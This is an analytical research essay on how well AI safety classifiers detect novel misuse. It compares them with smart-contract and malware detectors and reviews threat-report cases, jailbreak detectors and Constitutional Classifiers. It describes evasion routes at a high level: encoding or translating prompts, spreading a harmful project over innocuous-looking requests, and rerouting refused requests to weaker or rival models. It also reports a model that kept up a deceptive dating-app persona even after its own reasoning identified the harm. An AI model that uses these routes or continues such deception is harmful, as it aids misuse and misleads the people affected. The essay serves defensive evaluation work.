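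Opus 5 drafted the entire orthopoxvirus application in about an hour, and the classifiers did not block it because the research was dual-use and focused on weakening the virus. Opus 5 also takes over when Fable 5's biology classifier blocks a request. Passing a request to a less capable model limits the help a user gets, but that model may still complete the task.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone can't allow beneficial uses in such technical areas while preventing harmful ones, because it can't reliably identify a user's intent. It wants to offer advanced biological abilities only to users it has verified. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication and called the findings "chilling". The word "blocked" in the headline fits the chikungunya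 case better than the toxin projects, where the classifier let most of the work through before Anthropic banned the accounts.

The report also covers software for conventional weapons, a category that was new since Anthropic's previous threat report in November 2025. It describes six operations, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

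Anthropic's rules already prohibited weapons development when conventional weapons first appeared in the threat reports. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers designed to detect work on weapons and powerful explosives. The timing suggests that its earlier classifiers covered this harm poorly, although the company does not describe what they covered.

Other cases showed the fourth degree of novelty, where the harm is visible only across many requests. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane on its own.

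The largest such case was a network of more than 20 dating apps whose operator presented AI characters as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. On its own, an exchange looked like ordinary role play and did not show that the operator was deceiving people for money. In a few exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued, so missing context does not explain every failure.

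Anthropic found the same contrast when an Iranian group used Claude to develop malware. Claude refused nine of ten requests that were obviously malicious, but the safeguards were less consistent on the smaller tasks that made up the rest of the project. Anthropic now retains all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that are spread over many requests.

### Classifiers that were not running

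In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had been off for a large group of users from May 2025, when it first released models with these classifiers, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap affected the platforms on which contractors talk to the company's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

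A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so there were no flagged conversations to review. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable people it worries about. The company's first risk report, in February 2026, did not consider these platforms.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Another 378 came from exercises in which contractors tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 random transcripts from those exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

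This is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 had high recall. The Next Web mentions no check of transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag. A random sample of those, like the one Zheng and colleagues took of cleared contracts, would have put an upper limit on how much misuse the search missed. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist.

In a smaller incident on the same platforms, a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks without biological classifiers that block requests. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Better detection of novel attacks would not have helped in either incident.

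The bird flu case in the threat report is a less clear example. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic places in its weakest class of models and describes as less safeguarded. That suggests they had narrower biological classifiers or none. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

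The classifiers on the stronger models had worked, and the researcher had used weaker models instead. Requests can also move to another company's model. The chikungunya researchers reached Claude through another company's platform, whose developer had set it up to send a request to a competitor's model if Claude refused it. This matters because, as FAR.AI's comparison shows, an attacker who fails with Claude Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5.

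### What a report of detected cases leaves out

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. In the chikungunya case, the classifier's block prompted the investigation that uncovered the wider platform. Anthropic found the weapons operations through internal investigations. These examples show that misuse can be discovered even when a classifier allows much of it, but not how often.

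Nobody can calculate recall from the ten cases Anthropic reported, because the number of undetected operations is unknown. The same problem applies to the 34 reentrancy flaws in the smart-contract study. Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases for its report, so the share that were new in kind is weak evidence about misuse in general.

The report describes no misuse of Fable 5 or the Mythos models apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Strong safeguards may be one reason, but Fable 5 was available for only about two of the roughly nine months covered, and the report would not include an operation that evaded every safeguard.

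If two methods find misuse independently, the overlap between them can be used to estimate how many cases both miss. In an invented example, a classifier finds 40 operations, outside tips reveal 30, and 12 are on both lists. The classifier therefore caught 12 of the 30 tipped operations, or 40%. If it catches 40% of all operations, there are about 100 in total, and 42 are on neither list. Anthropic does not report how many cases came from each source. Its sources are also not independent, since investigators sometimes start from a classifier's flag, which would make such an estimate too low.

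Developers also use detected cases to improve their classifiers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It then updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users. The update should help detect similar users, but the data include no operations that escaped notice.

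In one search described in the September report, Anthropic started from who the users were rather than from suspicious requests. It examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 distinct biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. This approach could find work that the classifiers had missed, but Anthropic does not report how many of the 35 efforts its classifiers had flagged.

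## Where does the comparison with smart-contract tools hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best for testing. In both fields, a detector's score on attacks from a familiar collection poorly predicts its score on attacks from elsewhere, and malware researchers have found the same. The comparison is much weaker for predicting how many attacks a safety classifier will miss, because the tools in the 2023 study search a program for flaws before anyone attacks it, whereas a classifier checks for attacks as they arrive.

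### The argument in three premises

An argument from contracts to classifiers needs three premises:

1. A detector encodes the attacks its builders had seen.
2. Tests drawn from those same attacks hide what it misses.
3. Attackers move to whatever it does not cover.

To see how they fit together, let *q* be the share of future attacks that are novel, *r*ₖ the detector's recall on known attacks and *r*ₙ its recall on novel ones. Its recall on all future attacks is

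(1 − *q*)*r*ₖ + *q**r*ₙ,

and a test made up of known attacks overstates this by

*q*(*r*ₖ − *r*ₙ).

As an invented example, suppose a detector catches 98% of known attacks and 60% of novel ones, and 30% of future attacks are novel (*q* = 0.3). A test on known attacks then overstates recall on future attacks by about 11 percentage points. The test is fair if detectors handle novel attacks as well as known ones, or if novel attacks are very rare, so the argument needs both the premise about what detectors encode and the premise about what attackers do. For an attacker who uses only novel attacks, *q* is 1.

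### What detectors encode

The results for reentrancy tools support the first premise fairly well. Oyente, Mythril, Securify and Sailfish did far worse on contracts that people had attacked than on contracts from a research collection. Slither is an exception, because it also uses fixed rules but did well on both.

A rule can also describe what a program should do instead of what past attackers did. *CrossGuard*, the system in *Enforcing Control Flow Integrity on DeFi Smart Contracts* (2025), restricts the paths that a transaction can take through a project's code. (DeFi, or decentralised finance, means financial services that run on smart contracts.) Developers configure it once, at deployment, and it needs no training set of harmless transactions. It blocked the vast majority of attacks in its benchmark, which includes those on Bacon Protocol and Revest Finance, two of the eight in the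 2023 study. Its designers could study those attacks first, so this was not a blind test.

For AI, tests on held-out attack families count against a strict version of the premise. BERT caught most jailbreaks from families left out of its training, and the detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* missed almost no attacks.

Fomin provides better evidence for a looser version, in which a classifier encodes the collection it learned from. He used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into features meant to correspond to single concepts. He then compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, *w*, with its weight *w*₍₋ᵢ₎ after leaving out dataset *i*:

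retention = the smallest value of *w*₍₋ᵢ₎ / *w* over all datasets *i*.

A feature with retention near 1 matters about as much whichever dataset is missing. If retention is near zero or negative, the feature's usefulness depended on one particular dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were such shortcuts, depending on the language model. Several standard remedies, including reweighting the training examples, did not close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

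The premise therefore holds loosely in both fields, but a classifier's failures are harder to predict because nobody chose the shortcuts it uses. People wrote the reentrancy rules, so an expert can read them and work out what they will miss.

### Whether tests hide the gap

This premise has the best support. Besides the results for Oyente and the others, contract security has a close parallel to Fomin's experiment. *GenDetect* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares new transactions with past attacks. Its accuracy was 98% in cross-validation on one collection, but fell to 76% when the researchers trained it on one collection and tested it on another. The accuracy of Forta, a commercial monitor, fell from 90% to 65%.

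The age of the training data has a similar effect. *SEASONED* (2025) compares detectors of attackers' contracts after training them on either a random 10% of a collection or the oldest 10%. Detectors based on graph neural networks did significantly worse when trained on the oldest contracts. The paper's own system did best on the newer contracts, with an F1 of 0.93 against 0.73 for the runner-up.

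Researchers who use AI to find flaws in ordinary software have started to design tests for this problem. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) attributes the overestimates of accuracy from random splits to projects, time periods and recurring fixes that appear in both training and test data. It uses separate test groups for familiar fixes, new kinds of fix, unfamiliar projects and flaws disclosed in 2024, so a developer can see which kind of unfamiliarity makes a tool less accurate.

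Public tests of safety classifiers have some of the same weaknesses. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) criticises several popular prompt collections for relying on outdated, repetitive templates. The harmless prompts in these collections are often so simple that a classifier can score well by flagging words such as "ignore" or "override".

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guardrails' accuracy on public benchmarks with their accuracy on new prompts. Accuracy was lower on the new prompts, with drops ranging from 6.5 points for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B to 57.2 points for Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the highest overall accuracy. The paper suggests that the guardrails overfit to public benchmarks or that test prompts leaked into the training data. But the new prompts may also have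 been harder. To separate the effects of difficulty and novelty, the researchers would have had to train a guardrail on prompts similar to the new ones and measure how much it improved.

The hidden gap can also be small, as it was in the held-out family test by Hawkins and colleagues, where nearly all the jailbreaks came from one collection. The premise probably holds better for new sources than for new attack families that resemble old ones.

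### Whether attackers move

Most of the eight attacks in the 2023 study were more complicated than the textbook case. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because developers had learned to avoid the old flaw, so the added complexity is not proof that attackers were avoiding the tools. Tutorials cover the DAO attack, and ready-made locks are widely available. Of the contracts they could analyse, the tools flagged 22.6% of those written in the oldest versions of Solidity and 1.4% of those in the newest.

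The tools' trouble with newer code does not explain that fall. Mythril could still analyse about half of the newest contracts, yet its own flag rate fell from 30% to under 2%. Nearly all the flags were false, so this drop shows a change in how people write contracts and is only indirect evidence that real flaws became rarer. Attackers may have moved on because the easy targets had gone, regardless of the detectors.

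Something similar can happen with language models. Developers train models to refuse known jailbreaks, so attackers need new ones even if no classifier is running.

The main objection to this premise is that attackers often don't need new methods. Cai and colleagues found that over 69% of DeFi attacks closely resembled earlier ones. They counted more than 750 repeats of disclosed attacks in three years, with losses of about $2 billion. *DeFiScreener* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects that shared a vulnerable function. Attackers hit both on July 20, 2023, seven hours apart.

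We can conclude that *q* is at most 31% for contracts only if the detector's builders update it after every attack. If nobody updates it, a copied attack can be as new to the detector as the original was. Most attacks in the study by Chaliasos and colleagues involved flaws for which the tools had no rule, so the tools would also have missed any repeat of those attacks.

Known kinds of attack also keep working against AI models with weak defences, as FAR.AI's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 showed. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of change over time. The paper used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first, and 5.5% after nine more months.

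That is a large relative increase, but the detector still caught about 94% of jailbreaks at the end, far better than most of the reentrancy tools did on real attacks. Where the training data came from may have mattered more than its age. With thresholds set at a false-positive rate of 1%, Meta's Prompt Guard missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks, compared with 2.0% for the detector trained on the first month of this collection. (The two detectors also differ in other ways, so their training data may not account for the whole difference.)

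The test probably understates how fast attacks change. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates, sampled repeatedly and combined with different harmful questions. Piet and colleagues based how often each template appeared on its votes on a jailbreak-sharing website. They left out automated attacks and attacks spread over several turns. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it, so the study measures changes in which jailbreaks are popular and provides little evidence about attackers who respond to a classifier.

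### The same pattern in malware and intrusion detection

Security researchers knew about this problem long before safety classifiers existed. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why machine learning was rarely used in practice to detect network intrusions, even though it was common in research. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at finding activity similar to what it has seen than at finding something new, whereas researchers had hoped to use it to find new attacks.

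*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect for Android malware. It used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, to test two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. Under cross-validation, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the classifiers were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

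Malware comes in families of closely related programs. As with jailbreaks, a random split of the data usually puts at least one member of each family in the training set, but in real use the training set lacks the newest families.

In another test, Pendlebury and colleagues took the malware and the harmless apps from different periods. MaMaDroid's F1 was 0.65, twice its score in the realistic test, probably because it could partly tell the periods apart instead of recognising malware. Fomin's safety classifiers could rely on differences between datasets in the same way.

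The other result comes from tests in which 90% of the apps in both the training and test data were malware. Testing in time order hardly lowered the F1 scores, with DREBIN going from 0.98 to 0.94 and MaMaDroid from 0.97 to 0.96. But a classifier that flagged every app would have scored about 0.95 on that test set, so the high scores are no evidence that either classifier still worked. Some collections for testing safety classifiers also contain far more attacks than harmless prompts.

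Newer malware detectors age in much the same way. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) assembled 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained detectors on those from 2013. One detector, which applied the standard method LightGBM to features from the apps' files, had an F1 of 0.92 on apps from 2014. Its F1 fell to 0.40 for 2016–2017 and 0.36 for 2018–2025, with large differences between years.

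AUC fell much less, from 0.98 to 0.82 and 0.84. The detector still ranked apps moderately well, so part of the problem was probably a threshold that no longer suited the data. Harmless apps changed even more than malware as Android and its programming tools developed. Ordinary use of language models is also changing quickly, which could raise a classifier's false-positive rate even if attacks stayed the same.

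Updating helped, but the score of a method that added 400 newly labelled apps each month still fell from 0.96 to 0.71. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the earlier malware study, also warns that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even when retrained.

One recent result suggests the decline is avoidable. *Moirae* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that judges apps without training on a malware collection. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while CL-Malware, a trained detector, fell from 92% to 62%. However, the general-purpose models behind such agents were probably trained on text written after 2021, including some about the malware in the test. A fair time-ordered test would need a model whose training ended before the apps appeared. The agents' recall also fell to about 77% in 2021, a drop the accuracy figures don't show.

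The size of the decline also depends on the experiment. *MARD* (2026) puts the accuracy of CL-Malware in 2021 at 71%, almost ten points higher than *Moirae* does.

The pattern is therefore general, although the drop ranges from a few points to most of a detector's usefulness. The rows in this table use different measures, so the drops can't be compared across rows.

| Detector | What changed in the test | Measure | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
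|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (malware) | Later apps | F1 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid (malware) | Later apps | F1 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| LightGBM (malware) | Apps 5–12 years newer | F1 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| GenDetect (DeFi attacks) | Another collection | Accuracy | 98% | 76% |
| Fomin's probe (malicious prompts) | Other datasets | AUC | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| BERT (jailbreaks) | Held-out families | Recall | 98.3% | 96.8% |
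| Piet and colleagues' detector (jailbreaks) | Up to nine months later | Recall | 99.8% | 94.5% |

### Scanners and monitors

The biggest mismatch is that a reentrancy tool checks whether anyone could ever attack a program before it is deployed, while a safety classifier checks live traffic for attacks in progress. The closest AI equivalent to a reentrancy tool is a search for weaknesses in the model itself, such as FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks. In contract security, a classifier's closest equivalent is a tool that monitors transactions as they run.

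Monitors such as Sereum and ReSect have done much better than the scanners in the 2023 study. A scanner has to account for everything an attacker might do, while a monitor examines an actual attack. Classifiers have the same advantage as monitors, so zero detections out of eight is the wrong figure to apply to them.

GenDetect shows what a monitor can learn from earlier attacks. Let *A* be the set of steps in a known attack and *B* the set of steps in a new transaction. Their similarity is

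Sim(*A*, *B*) = 1 − |*A* \ *B*| / |*A*|,

where *A* \ *B* contains the steps of the attack that are missing from the transaction. If the attack has eight steps and the transaction includes six of them, the similarity is 0.75. Extra steps in the transaction make no difference, and neither does their order. GenDetect calculates this separately for widely used currencies and for a project's own tokens, takes a weighted average, and flags the transaction if the result is above a threshold of about 0.7.

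The system found 56 previously undisclosed attacks. But Cai and colleagues designed it to catch imitations of known attacks, and they write that no system can anticipate entirely new categories. Even this system, the closer comparison to safety classifiers, can therefore miss new kinds of attack, though it is less likely to do so than the scanners were.

Classifiers are better placed to stop attacks than many transaction monitors. *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (2025) explains that some attacks finish too quickly for a monitor to respond, and that others travel through private channels it cannot see. A classifier on a company's own service sits between the user and the model, so it can read every request and hold back the answer. It loses this advantage if a setting turns it off, as happened at Anthropic, or if people run the model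 on their own computers.

However, false alarms are a bigger problem for a classifier than for a scanner. Someone can review a scanner's warnings before the contract goes live, but a classifier's false alarm may interrupt a user before anyone can check it. Chaliasos and colleagues surveyed 49 developers and auditors and found that auditors still preferred tools with few false alarms, because they had to sort through the warnings. In the same survey, 38% of the auditors did not find security tools useful.

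The reentrancy tools flagged about 17% of the contracts they analysed, while Anthropic set one classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Scanner developers can sometimes catch an unfamiliar variant by making a rule very broad, as Mythril's developers did. Classifier developers can rarely do the same outside a few high-risk subjects, because the classifier would refuse too many ordinary conversations, which puts classifiers at a disadvantage.

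### Meaning, answers and updates

The tools in the 2023 study follow fixed rules about the order of operations, whereas a classifier can learn something about what a request means, so rewording the request may make little difference to its output. A smart-contract tool called DeFiScreener provides some evidence for this advantage. It uses a language model to turn each function in a contract into a list of numbers that represents the function's purpose, then looks for similar functions from past attacks. It flagged 14 of 17 real attacks in a test meant to imitate attacks that are not yet known. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 57% to 96%.

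DeFiScreener still depends on historical cases, so it can recognise a variant of an old attack more easily than an unprecedented one. The meaning a classifier learns is also less dependable than it sounds, given the shortcuts that Fomin found and the encoded requests that Llama Guard missed.

Classifiers can also check the model's answer for a familiar harm, which helps when the jailbreak is new. A reentrancy scanner has no access to an attack's result, although a transaction monitor may detect money leaving a contract. Piet and colleagues' second detector, which looks for harmful answers, found some automated attacks that their trained detector had missed.

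Reading the model's answer doesn't help a classifier detect an attack if the answer is disguised or harmless by itself, or if the harm is outside the classifier's scope, as with the toxin research that Anthropic's classifiers allowed.

Updating a classifier also helps more than updating a contract tool. Developers can update both, but a better scanner does not protect a vulnerable contract already on the blockchain, because developers usually cannot patch the contract. An updated classifier protects the model from the next request onwards, so a new attack may work for weeks instead of indefinitely, provided somebody notices it.

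### Attempts, bans and hidden failures

Contract code is public, so an attacker can study it and rehearse on a private copy without alerting anyone. To attack a company's AI service, people usually have to send their attempts through the company's own system, which can record them and close the account. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads to a ban with probability *b*. The chance of success before a ban is

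*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of leading to a ban, an attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed. Bans help less if banned users can return. An attacker with ten accounts has about a 62% chance of succeeding at least once. These calculations treat attempts as independent, and a skilled attacker who learns from each failure would do better.

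Attackers can also sometimes succeed by repeating a failed jailbreak, because a language model may answer the same request differently each time. Contracts have no close parallel, since the same transaction, run on a contract in the same state, always has the same result. Account bans favour classifiers overall, but mainly against attackers who need many attempts and cannot easily replace their accounts.

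Missed attacks are easier to find for smart contracts than for jailbreak filters, because blockchains are public and people notice when millions of dollars disappear. Researchers could therefore collect the attacks first and then check which tools would have flagged them. Chaliasos and colleagues also used the absence of attacks as evidence. They reasoned that most other warnings about the contracts they studied were either false or of no use to an attacker, because those contracts had held millions of dollars and attackers had a strong reason to look for flaws.

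Safety classifiers have no comparable test. Someone who obtains dangerous instructions may never use them or tell anyone, and the conversation stays in a company's private records. Piet and colleagues would have preferred to test detectors on real traffic from AI companies, but privacy restrictions ruled this out. This difference makes missed attacks harder to count, though it does not make classifiers miss more of them. Developers also cannot train a classifier on an attack they never discover.

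Malware research shows how missed attacks can inflate a detector's measured score. Pendlebury et al. and Kamol et al. both labelled an app malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and harmless if none did. Malware that every product missed would be labelled harmless, and a detector that also missed it would be scored as correct. *EMBER2024* (2025), a collection of about 3.2 million files, partly addresses this with a separate set of malicious files that no antivirus product detected at first. Researchers could build that set because the files were later identified as malicious, but a harmful conversation may never be identified.

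The table sorts the findings about contract tools by how far they apply to safety classifiers.

| Finding about contract tools | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on familiar collections overstate performance elsewhere | Fully | Tests of jailbreak, malware and transaction detectors show the same pattern |
| Detectors miss harms that nobody told them to look for | Fully | Anthropic's classifiers allowed toxin research outside their scope |
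| Most flags are wrong when real cases are rare enough | Fully | This follows from the arithmetic of precision, though a low false-positive rate helps |
| A detector recognises only the pattern it was built for | In part | Classifiers often catch new families that resemble old ones, but also learn shortcuts |
| Attacks move away from what detectors cover | In part | Old attacks often still work, and evidence on attackers' motives is thin |
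| Broad rules can catch unfamiliar variants | In part | Classifiers can rarely afford as many false alarms |
| The tools missed all eight real attacks | Not at all, as a figure | They scanned code before deployment and never saw the attacks |
| A missed flaw usually stays in the deployed program | Not at all, for hosted models | Developers can update the classifier |
| Successful attacks usually become public | Not at all | Misuse may leave no public trace |

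## Can a classifier be built to catch attacks nobody has seen, and at what cost?

Developers can build classifiers that catch many new ways of requesting a familiar harm. New kinds of harm are more difficult to catch, although Anthropic reports promising results from having Claude review its own conversations. Developers have tried four approaches, each of which refuses some harmless requests, takes computing or staff time, or causes delay.

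### Defining the harm instead of the method

Nobody can list every future jailbreak, but a developer can list what no jailbreak should obtain. Anthropic built a system on this idea in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which it published in January 2025. The method has three steps:

1. Write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that describe which content to allow and which to block. For example, the rules might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.
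2. Have a language model write many requests and answers on both sides of each rule. Translate some of them, and rewrite others in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The second one scores an answer while the main model is still writing it.

The rules describe content rather than attack methods, so they don't go out of date when someone invents a new jailbreak. The training data still depends partly on known attacks because of the rewriting in step 2.

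Anthropic paid outsiders to attack an early version of its classifier. In an estimated 3,000 hours of work, 183 people found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that would get detailed answers to most of ten forbidden questions. This is better evidence about new methods than most tests on attack families held out of training, because the participants could invent their own attacks and change tactics after each failure. But the forbidden subject stayed the same throughout, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier would catch new kinds of harm.

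Nobody broke the early version, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing for everyday use. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a language model. These succeeded 86% of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4% of the time against the protected one. The new version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%. When Anthropic let the public attack it in February 2025, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

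The 2026 successor, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, has much lower overhead. It refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needs about a fortieth of the computing their exchange classifier would need to check everything. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in 1,700 hours and 198,000 queries. At the 2025 system's rate they would have found three or four, so the successor is probably at least as strong, but with numbers this small the improvement could be luck.

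The approach covers only the harms its rules describe. Anthropic describes its classifiers as Claude models, either given instructions or specially trained, that each look for specific types of violation. If no rule covers a harm, as with the toxin research that Anthropic's classifiers allowed, being good at detecting jailbreaks won't help. Rules are easy to write, and a developer can quickly produce new training data from them, but someone first has to think of the harm.

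### Blocking a safety margin

A developer can also block requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones. A new attack then has to look clearly harmless to get through, not just slightly less suspicious than the attacks in the training data.

Anthropic uses such a margin in Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. It divides cyber use into four categories and wants to block two of them, prohibited use and high-risk dual use. It also blocks some requests from the other two, low-risk dual use and benign use, so that fewer high-risk requests get through. These extra blocked requests are the margin, and Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

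A wider margin blocks more harmless work because the scores of harmless and harmful requests overlap. As an invented example, suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Attacks follow the same curve with a higher mean, μ. If the classifier blocks everything that scores at least τ, then

share of harmless requests blocked = Φ(−τ),

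share of attacks blocked = Φ(μ − τ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*. The table compares familiar attacks (μ = 4) with new attacks that look fairly suspicious (μ = 2.5) and new attacks that look just like harmless requests (μ = 0).

| Harmless requests blocked | Familiar attacks blocked | Suspicious new attacks blocked | Innocent-looking new attacks blocked |
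|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 28% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 95% | 57% | 1% |
| 5% | 99% | 80% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the classifier blocks nearly three times as many suspicious new attacks as in the top row, but also 50 times as many harmless requests. A margin barely helps catch new attacks that look innocent. Such attacks exist, since the prompt-injection detectors Biswas tested gave the attacks they missed scores close to zero.

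In cybersecurity, much of the burden falls on the people who defend computer systems. Anthropic itself argues that reports of security flaws help defenders, who learn what to fix, more than they help attackers. It accepts that the margin will sometimes catch benign work, such as taking malware apart to see how it works, but its post gives no figures for how often this happens.

The margin may also help by limiting a jailbreak to the requests inside it. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale that takes this into account. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability an attacker gains, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find it. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores.

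Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The margin therefore has to move as public tools improve.

### Flagging unfamiliar prompts

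Before an attack arrives, developers have to decide how to define harms and how far to widen margins. Alternatively, they can detect when a prompt is unlike the training data, and then train the classifier on it.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed in *AdaptiveGuard* why a fixed guardrail might need help with unfamiliar attacks. They disguised each of 100 unsafe plain-language prompts in three ways. Llama Guard blocked 72% of the plain prompts but far fewer of the disguised ones.

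| Form of the prompt | Blocked by Llama Guard |
|---|---|
| Plain language | 72% |
| Jailbreak template | 50% |
| Hidden in computer code | 20% |
| Standard text encoding | 12% |

With 100 prompts in each row, these drops are too large to be chance. The harm was the same in every row, so the losses came from the disguise. But two of the three disguises make a request hard to read, so the drops may reflect a weakness on unreadable text more than on new strategies in general. That would fit the researchers' earlier DecipherGuard study, where disguised text accounted for most of Llama Guard's decline.

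AdaptiveGuard adds a test for unfamiliar prompts to a small classifier. It works in four steps:

1. Train GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 137 million parameters, on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts in plain language.
2. For a new prompt *x*, take the list of numbers *f*(*x*) that the classifier computes near its final layer.
3. Measure how far *f*(*x*) is from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the training data:

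   *dₖ*(*x*) = √[(*f*(*x*) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μₖ)].

*k* is either "safe" or "unsafe", μₖ is the average for that label, and Σ describes how much the training prompts vary. If the smaller of the two distances is above a threshold, the method treats the prompt as unfamiliar and uses it to update the classifier.

This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much prompts normally vary in each direction. Suppose training prompts typically differ from the average by 2 units in one direction and 0.5 in another, and that the two kinds of variation are unrelated. A prompt 2 units from the average in the first direction has a distance of 1, which is ordinary, but the same difference in the second direction gives a distance of 4. Yang and colleagues got the best results with the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training distances, so about 1% of the training prompts would count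 as unfamiliar.

The update uses LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. This is quick and should help the classifier keep what it learned before. Each update took 0.6 seconds and 1.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 2 seconds and 27 gigabytes for the same procedure on the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard.

### How well AdaptiveGuard adapts

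The distance test caught 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks from ten attack methods, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. Those figures imply about 33 false alarms among 954 plain-language prompts, or 3.5%. If that false-alarm rate held in a service where one prompt in 1,000 was a jailbreak, only about one flag in 37 would be correct. The rest would be harmless prompts that were unfamiliar to the classifier, much as most of the reentrancy tools' warnings were about sound contracts.

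The system learns from what it flags. In the experiment, Yang and colleagues updated the classifier only with jailbreaks that the distance test had correctly identified. In real use, someone would have to separate those jailbreaks from the false alarms, or the classifier would learn to block unusual but harmless text.

The ten methods may also have been less new than they seem. To improve the distance test, the researchers had trained it with 17,176 jailbreak prompts from a public collection. They used these as examples of unfamiliar prompts, not to teach the classifier which prompts were unsafe. Even so, any test attack that shares a strategy with that collection was not new to the detector.

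For each attack, the researchers set aside 50 prompts for testing and updated the classifier on the others, one at a time. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, and Llama Guard after a median of four. Encoded text and translation into Zulu took longer. When the researchers trained one copy of AdaptiveGuard on all ten attacks in sequence, it blocked every test prompt. But they tested each attack right after training on it, so this doesn't show whether the classifier could still detect the first attack after training on the tenth.

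The researchers checked whether the updates damaged AdaptiveGuard's performance on plain-language prompts. It kept an F1 of about 0.85, compared with 0.80 for Llama Guard. But 640 of the 954 prompts are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would also score 0.80. When the researchers retrained all of AdaptiveGuard's parameters instead of using LoRA, it blocked every jailbreak and scored 0.80, which is almost exactly what a classifier that flags nearly everything would do. The LoRA version scored somewhat higher, but the test contained no harmless prompts in code, encoded text or role play, which a newly updated classifier is most likely to block by mistake.

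### A guardrail that retrains in production

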